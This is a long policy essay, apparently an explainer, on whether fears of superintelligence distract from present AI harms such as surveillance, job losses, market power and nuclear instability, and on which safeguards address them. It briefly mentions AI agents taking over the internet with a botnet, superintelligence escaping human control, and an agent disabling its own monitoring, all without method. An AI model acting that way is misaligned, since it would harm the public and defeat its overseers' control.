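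Li and colleagues use the comparison with social media to suggest hypotheses to test, not to prove that AI does cumulative harm, and they don't rank such harms above existential threats. Their argument makes the lack of evidence for these harms less reassuring, but it isn't evidence that they occur. It also mostly concerns individual users, and a change in many people's habits is much less severe than the collapse of a society.

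Even a harm that everyone can see may not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. For example, a dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year has a 13% chance of lasting a century (0.98¹⁰⁰). If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the dictatorship would have a 90% chance of lasting a century but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. AI could therefore help a dictatorship last longer than a human lifetime without making it permanent.

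A permanent regime would have to remove almost every way it could fall. Surveillance and armed drones could reduce the danger from crowds and disloyal soldiers, but they still need technicians. They also don't settle who rules after the dictator dies or stop a rival country from winning a war or doing better. A regime without these weaknesses would probably need control of the whole world and AI that could run and repair itself.

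A more practical test for a single institution is whether it could keep running long enough to replace its AI with people. Suppose a tax office has replaced its clerks with AI and would need two years to hire and train new ones. If its money and working software would last three years, it can still switch back without an interruption. If they would last only six months, it can't, even if the law requires human control. An auditor could measure both periods and see whether the margin is shrinking. Many such offices could lose their margin before anyone noticed, especially if they all relied on the same supplier. But they could still rebuild after a painful interruption, so failing the test would be a warning of severe harm without proving that the harm would be permanent.

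Extinction is the hardest outcome for present AI to cause. Unemployment and surveillance leave people alive, and even nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could die of hunger after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests. By that estimate, about three billion people would survive, and nobody knows whether they could rebuild.

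## Does concern about superintelligence crowd out these risks?

Existing AI would struggle to cause extinction, so people who care most about preventing extinction tend to worry about superintelligence instead. Critics object that this leaves less help for the people whom existing AI already harms. The two concerns could compete for public attention, research money, political effort and influence over policy. A law aimed at the most powerful future models might even make a present harm worse, rather than just neglect it.

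A falling share of attention doesn't prove that one concern has crowded out another. Suppose a parliament holds 10 hearings a year on AI, 8 of them about present harms. After a scare about superintelligence, it holds 30 a year, 12 of them about present harms. The share of hearings about present harms has fallen from 80% to 40%, but the number has risen by 50%.

### The warnings of September 2026

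The dispute intensified after warnings from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

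A few days later, on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The swarm would consist of many copies of a somewhat better model and would not have to be superintelligent, so this fear has a good deal in common with Dafoe's.

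Two days after Amodei's call, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction gave executives a convenient way to avoid the growing cross-party opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms. She did not claim to know whether the executives were sincere, and her argument doesn't depend on it.

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic describes how a US special operations analyst used a chatbot in the spring to write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials looked into the report and called off the operation. The incident required only a chatbot and an analyst who trusted it,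 and it illustrates Dafoe's worry about nuclear powers better than the research on submarines does.

O'Sullivan's essay in Noema magazine, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, explains how the distraction might work. Executives who warn of a future catastrophe become the experts governments consult about preventing it. Philanthropists fund research on it, and young researchers follow the money and prestige. Governments then write their strictest rules for future models, while workers managed by algorithm have to rely on older laws. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but its strongest requirements applied to developers of very large models. O'Sullivan notes that automated surveillance needs only "pattern matching at scale", which is close to what Dafoe said about the AI of 2017.

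In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) adds that dominant firms can use their reputation for safety to escape antitrust and privacy rules, and that the public may come to accept present harms as necessary to avoid a worse one. He distinguishes observable risks, such as job displacement and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence, and wants governments to deal with the observable risks first.

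That division supports Dafoe's argument less than it seems to. El Louadi's evidence for job displacement is that more than 300 million jobs are at risk, which measures exposure rather than job losses. Mass unemployment has not happened, and nobody has shown that sensors can find most nuclear submarines. If governments worked only on observable harms, they would neglect two of Dafoe's four channels as well as superintelligence.

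### The case for putting superintelligence first

People who prioritize the risk from superintelligence argue that it could arrive soon and that a mistake might be permanent. A city that keeps its face-recognition cameras until 2030 instead of 2027 has three more years of surveillance, but it can still remove them. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, people might never regain it. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 Nature editorial against talking about AI doomsday, defends the related rule that the more disastrous an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

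The rule doesn't separate the two concerns cleanly, since a nuclear war would also be disastrous and wouldn't require superintelligence. Much therefore depends on how soon superintelligence might arrive. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours. At that pace, they would grow tenfold in a year, to about seven working weeks, and exceed a working year after two years.

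Measurement uncertainty hardly changes this conclusion. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, an error that large shifts the date at which a model reaches any given horizon by only about four months.

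It is harder to know how well the tests reflect ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's tests with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. If the task lengths in OpenAI's data were growing at the same rate as the projections, they would be about a year and a half behind. Naam found that the gap was widening, so the delay could be much longer.

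Models also do worse when a computer can't check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to research takes the same kind of judgement.

Still, AI is already speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an earlier METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Human researchers are still in charge, so this is not yet the runaway self-improvement that some people fear. But El Louadi's claim a year earlier that progress showed no sign of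 such feedback is now out of date.

### What if AI is a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take a third position. They agree that AI will keep improving, but they expect its effects to arrive more slowly than its abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades.

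Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing it into products, and deciding to use those products. Suppose a laboratory invents a model that can read X-rays. A company still has to build it into equipment, a hospital has to buy the equipment, and radiologists have to change how they work. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They expect people to remain in control of AI that is much better than today's, and they expect controlling it to become a growing part of people's jobs.

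Their worries overlap heavily with Dafoe's. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, they consider inequality, concentrated power and support for authoritarian governments among the most pressing risks, and more likely than extinction.

Their forecast for jobs has done well so far. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that US economic growth has been about average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages have risen even in some jobs that looked vulnerable. The employment gap among young workers in exposed jobs is a partial exception. But 20 months is too short a time to confirm a forecast about decades. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 could also have expected low unemployment in 2026, so the low rate is weak evidence for either view over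 the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor expected adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Banks fit this forecast, since they have largely kept unpredictable AI out of their main trading and lending decisions. The Pentagon's use of Maven in Iran doesn't fit it, and neither does the analyst's use of a chatbot. Safety rules slow adoption only if somebody enforces them, and an individual can start using a chatbot long before their organisation has decided how to use it.

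Criminals can also adopt AI faster than hospitals can because, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, an attacker doesn't have to reorganise an institution first. They accept that schools, hospitals and power grids face real risks from cyberattacks, and that restricting access to the most advanced models might help for a short time. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens writes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that this is the wrong test. She asks instead whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

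Their most important objection is to the policies proposed as defences against superintelligence. In slides for a talk, Narayanan warned that many of them "require a concentration of both corporate and government power". The later essay explains that to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, license developers and decide which research they could publish. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and competitors can catch up within months, so the controls would have to become ever stricter.

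The few companies that kept their licences would face less competition and form the oligopoly that Dafoe feared. Berkowitz reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar accusation in September, saying that Amodei's proposals would concentrate power with Anthropic.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this objection is conditional, saying that drastic measures will make things much worse *if* AI turns out to be a normal technology. If superintelligence is possible and close, having many developers could be the greater danger, and a superintelligent system might not have to wait for slow institutions to adopt it. The disagreement is about whether such a system can exist, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about how slowly firms change has little bearing on that.

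### Do warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

The best evidence on public attention is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

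Hoes and Gilardi split participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

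The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, after allowing for the many hypotheses tested.

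| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
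| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the effects is negative, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. If the headlines distracted people, most of the effects should be negative. Given the published figures for the third experiment, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales is also unlikely. Participants in that experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

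But the scales let people rate both kinds of risk highly instead of making them choose. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following months of coverage, and Hoes and Gilardi cite research suggesting that alarmist reporting on AI often has existential themes. Hoes's summary is more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

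### Money and politics

Unlike the participants in the experiments, a legislature has to choose which risks to address, because its hearings, expert staff and days for debate are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though its committee did not rule out catastrophe.

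*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) tests the distraction argument step by step. For each supposed effect of talking about existential risk, the paper asks whether it happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it drew effort away from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of existential risk. Executives have a lot of influence on AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives gained influence over their own regulation while playing down their products' risks.

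They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement.

They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. (Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) Their examples show that politicians can work on both problems, but not how much they would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. The examples also don't address O'Sullivan's complaint that the executive order's strongest duties applied elsewhere.

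Narayanan and Kapoor have another explanation for the neglect. Protecting hospitals and schools requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate, which American government does badly. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the president can do much of it alone. Narayanan and Kapoor had yet to see concrete federal action even where people who worry about superintelligence agree with those who don't, such as on independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers. If they are right, ending discussion of superintelligence would not by itself get hospitals and schools protected.

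The available figures don't show a collapse in funding for work on AI's present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a grant worth about $115,000 a year. In August 2023, after human extinction from AI had become a prominent topic, the foundation gave it about $440,000 a year. That November, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures cover only a few funders and stop in 2023. Funding for superintelligence research may also have grown faster, and could have drawn researchers away from present harms even while grants for that work increased.

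### Can one agenda cover both?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that dividing the field into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, because the problems are connected. A method for explaining why a model rejected a loan application, for example, might also help researchers notice that a more capable model is pursuing the wrong goal.

In 2020, Carina Prunkl, also a co-author of Swoboda's, and Jess Whittlestone went further, arguing that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The risks in Dafoe's argument show why it matters to keep these questions separate.

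| Risk | AI required | When | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance, as in Xinjiang | Existing | Already | High | Severe, in one region |
| Lower pay for routine workers | Existing or simpler | Already | Fairly high | Moderate |
| Exposure of most nuclear submarines | Existing, with many more sensors | Decades, if ever | Low | Extreme |
| Loss of control over superintelligence | Far better than today's | Disputed | Low | Extreme |

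Exposure of the submarines is as uncertain and as extreme a risk as loss of control over superintelligence, but it would not require better AI. Critics who want evidence of present harm will find none, and people who worry about misaligned AI may consider it a matter for navies, so neither group has an obvious reason to study it.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI can make other existential risks worse, so even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to reduce those harms. The paper describes possible connections but doesn't estimate how strong they are, and weak connections would justify only a little spending.

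Not all work serves both purposes. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe. Funders would therefore still face some choices about spending even if everyone accepted that the problems are related.

In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe proposed a "portfolio of policy investments" covering different risks. He also advised against directing the whole research community at one problem, and said people should look for the problem that best suits their abilities. This suggests that the risks compete less for researchers than for money, since a labour economist who stops studying wages will not necessarily contribute much to making superintelligence safe.

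Splitting money between problems makes sense when extra spending on each one brings diminishing benefits. Suppose each doubling of a problem's budget prevents the same amount of additional harm. If a doubling prevents three times as much harm for superintelligence as for existing AI, the best split is 75% for superintelligence and 25% for existing AI. Someone who thinks a doubling prevents three times as much harm for existing AI would reverse those shares. Both people would fund both kinds of work, but they would disagree about where half of the money should go.

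The comparison with investment fails when one policy undoes another. An investor can profit from shares in two rival companies. But a government that licenses only a few AI developers to reduce the danger from superintelligence, and then funds new ones to prevent an oligopoly, may achieve neither goal.

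## Which safeguards address these risks, and would limits on frontier AI do so?

If governments stopped all training of frontier models and every company obeyed, nobody could reach superintelligence by training a better model. But people would keep using the models, sensors and weapons they already have.

| Risk | What drives it | What a training stop would change | What else could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
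| Job losses and lower pay | Firms adopting models already on sale | AI would never take over some tasks, but adoption would continue | Wage insurance, taxes on capital |
| Market power | Training costs, user data, scarce chips | Rivals would catch up on models, but not on chips or data centres | Shared data, easier switching between clouds |
| Market crashes | Many firms reacting to one signal or relying on one supplier | Very little | Trading halts, supervision of suppliers |
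| Mass surveillance | Cameras, purchased records, cheap software | Almost nothing | Warrants for purchased data, bans on some uses |
| Faster targeting, autonomous weapons | Existing models and small guidance programs | Almost nothing | Limits on how armies use them |
| Exposed nuclear weapons | Satellites, undersea sensors, fear of a first strike | Only the scenarios that need better AI would go away | Human control, more time to decide |

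A stop would help most with market power, because open-weight developers could probably match the leading models within a year. It would also give legislatures time to pass the measures in the last column, if they chose to use it.

At first, though, a stop might speed up deployment. Companies can use many of the same chips to train and run models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on running models for users. A company in that position could move all its chips to running models and run 3.5 times as many copies, probably at a lower price.

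### Why can a widely used model escape the EU's rules?

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on a model. Capabilities count as high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models with high-impact capabilities must assess and reduce their systemic risks.

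A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. It lists four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Unemployment, market power and state surveillance are not on the list. Developers must also look for other risks to fundamental rights and to society, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this indirect route will cover much beyond the four listed risks.

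The word "specific" excludes many risks. Hacker and colleagues compare three ways to read it and conclude, reluctantly, that a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. If an old language model can screen a population's messages about as well as a new one, the danger isn't specific to the new model, so on this reading it isn't a systemic risk, however large it is.

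The compute threshold has a similar gap, because it covers only the operations used to train a model, not those used to run it. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so this model took about 7 × 10^23 operations, a fourteenth of the 10^25 threshold. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a government used it to read 10,000 tokens a day about each of the EU's 450 million people, it would use as many operations in ten days as its training did, and would pass 10^25 in under five months.

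The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it may consider the number of users when it does. But the definition ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues point out that a model can therefore lose its systemic-risk status when better ones appear, even if people use it as much as before. They add that if capabilities stopped improving, it would become unclear which models were the "most advanced". That would make the law harder to apply in the situation Dafoe imagined.

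The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem because its strictest duties depend on the number of users. An online platform or search engine above the threshold of 45 million users must assess risks such as illegal content and harm to elections, whatever technology it uses. But a count of users leaves out the people a system watches, and a police camera system could watch 450 million people while having only a few thousand users.

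The AI Act's bans fit Dafoe's third channel much better, since they apply to uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. Since February 2025, the Act has banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first.

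These bans have two large gaps. The Act exempts military and national security uses, and it still lets police run face recognition on recorded footage. It classifies this police use as high-risk, which means safeguards apply, but the EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk uses until at least December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

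### Limits on the data that governments can buy

In the United States, the most direct measure against mass surveillance would be to require a warrant for data that agencies can now buy. The House of Representatives passed such a bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict these purchases. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon, 2026) argues that the law has not caught up with licence-plate readers, which can track dissenters.

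Local rules are easy to get around. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, which had restricted police use of face recognition, had asked other forces to run searches for them. A national rule on purchased data would be harder to evade in this way. It would also work whether an agency analysed the data with a frontier model or with simpler software.

### Wage insurance and taxes on capital

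Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and has to take a worse-paid one. The United States ran a wage insurance programme for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. It paid half the gap for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year.

Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. But the law behind it lapsed in July 2022, and the programme has not accepted new groups of workers since.

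The evidence for wage insurance is encouraging, but the policy is a poor fit for AI's effects on jobs so far. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing staff, and a graduate who can't find a first job has no previous wage to insure. Wage insurance also doesn't address a shift of income from workers to the owners of capital.

Taxes could reduce that shift. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the American tax system took more than 25% of income from labour but only about 5% of income from equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. At those rates, a firm can save money by automating a task even if the machine does it slightly less efficiently than a person. In 2025 Congress moved further in the same direction by permanently allowing firms to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it.

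### Shared data and easier switching

The court case against Google has produced a remedy aimed at the data loop. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. In Hagiu and Wright's terms, a newcomer that starts with some of the leader's data needs a smaller lead in its basic product. Mehta also banned exclusive deals to distribute Google's search engine and its Gemini app, but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026.

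This remedy can make government surveillance easier. Search records reveal a lot about people, and each additional company that holds them is another source from which a government could buy or demand them, unless someone first removes the details that identify users.

For cloud computing, the EU's Data Act has given customers a right to switch providers since September 2025, and from January 2027 providers will not be allowed to charge them for switching. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all stopped charging departing customers to transfer their data out in early 2024, soon after the Act entered into force, which suggests the law had some effect before these rules applied. But a hospital that switches would still have to rewrite its software to run on another company's cloud, which often costs more than the fees.

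### Trading halts and critical suppliers

Trading halts are the only safeguard here that has been tested many times in real markets. After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced five-minute trading pauses for any share whose price moves too far too quickly. They also tightened the rules for halting the whole market. Trading stopped for 15 minutes under those rules on four days in March 2020, and the market reopened in an orderly way each time.

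Halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 halts stopped trading in individual American shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose shares were frozen. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock market for the day after a fall of 7%. Investors hurried to sell before the market reached the limit, trading ended early twice in four days, and the regulator dropped the rule. A halt therefore needs to be short and hard to anticipate, or it gives people and their software a reason to sell before it begins.

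Halting frontier AI development would not help if a technology supplier to banks failed. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has let financial supervisors inspect technology companies that many banks depend on. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly developed language models. If banks come to rely directly on OpenAI or Anthropic, supervisors could add those companies to the list on that basis, regardless of how much compute their models took to train.

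### What have governments agreed about weapons?

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. The conference did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

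A treaty can have some effect without the great powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but legal trade in them nearly ended and casualties fell for years. The ban has weakened since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Rules on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure. They would also be harder to check than a mine ban, because a software update can let a drone choose its own targets without changing how it looks.

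The United States and China have made broader but less detailed statements. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

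*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes a growing international consensus that machines must never replace human judgement in a decision to launch nuclear weapons. Kimball considers this consensus necessary but insufficient, because the states that share it have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold one another to account. A president who approves an AI system's recommendation after 30 seconds would still count as a human in the loop. Kimball therefore also wants independent audits, technical barriers that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

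Of these, only the move away from prompt retaliation bears directly on Dafoe's fourth channel. It gives leaders more time to check an alarm, which makes them less likely to launch by mistake even if they fear their weapons are no longer well hidden. A promise about who decides to launch doesn't limit the satellites and sonar that might expose a rival's weapons.

### What would Amodei's proposals do?

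The most detailed recent plan for limits on frontier AI comes from the head of a company they would cover. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation to slow development down. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes what it would require:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
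- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the period as 60 to 90 days.
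- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Very little of this addresses Dafoe's channels. A model could pass every test for biological weapons and loss of control, and police could still use it to search purchased location data. Cyberattacks are the main exception, since criminals can already do wide damage with AI well short of superintelligence. Anthropic has made other proposals that address jobs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger safety net. These belong to a separate economic framework, so Congress could easily pass the safety rules without them.

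The waiting period would slow development, though how much depends on its length. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that runaway self-improvement might take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

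### Is it regulatory capture?

Within hours, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, alleged regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Ben Thompson (2026) makes a milder version of the point about Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. He accepts that the call may be sincere but notes that it would also be strategically useful to the leading companies.

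A law can answer Sacks's objection by exempting small firms. Lawfare reports that Amodei points to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which tie their provisions to annual revenue of at least $500 million. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and one with $100 million would spend 20%. With the exemption, no covered company would spend more than 4%. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden.

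An exemption based on compute would protect them less over time. In October, Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft bill, which had a threshold of 10^25 operations, and said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). He has a point about the threshold, because a well-funded start-up can afford that much compute. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million.

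Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's leaked bill from the opposite side, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic agreed to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In his November essay, Amodei also supports rules that a company seeking protection from the law would not want. He says that states should remain free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports these passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

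The charge is stronger against another part of the plan, in which, Stanton reports, Amodei wants tighter security for model weights and algorithmic secrets, and a crackdown on distillation. These measures would make it harder for Anthropic's competitors to catch up, including the open-weight developers who help hold prices down. They might reduce the danger from very capable models but increase the danger of oligopoly, much as Narayanan and Kapoor warned.

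A power to block model releases also carries a political risk, because the government could use it to punish critics. In August, a judge in California found that the Pentagon had already punished Anthropic for its criticism. With this power, the government could decide whether the company can sell a new model. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but it would help only to the extent that courts enforced it.

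### What is Congress considering?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would give the US government a similar power. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

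Passage of federal legislation is far from certain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. For now, the binding American rules come from states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

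### Which measures could serve both aims?

Incident reporting could help with both loss of control and the risks from existing AI if the rules defined an incident broadly enough. The definition would have to cover an agent disabling its own monitoring as well as a chatbot's false report that nearly leads to the boarding of a Chinese ship. A single reporting system could collect both, but only if developers and the organisations that use AI all had to report, because a developer may never learn what an army or a bank did with its model.

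Outside testing could also serve both aims, though each would need different tests. Evaluators with access to several companies' models could check whether the models fail on the same inputs, which no developer can easily do alone. Banks and hospitals could then choose suppliers whose errors differ. But testing needs staff and legal force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the government's evaluator could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. Under such a framework, an understaffed agency would do little to restrain developers.

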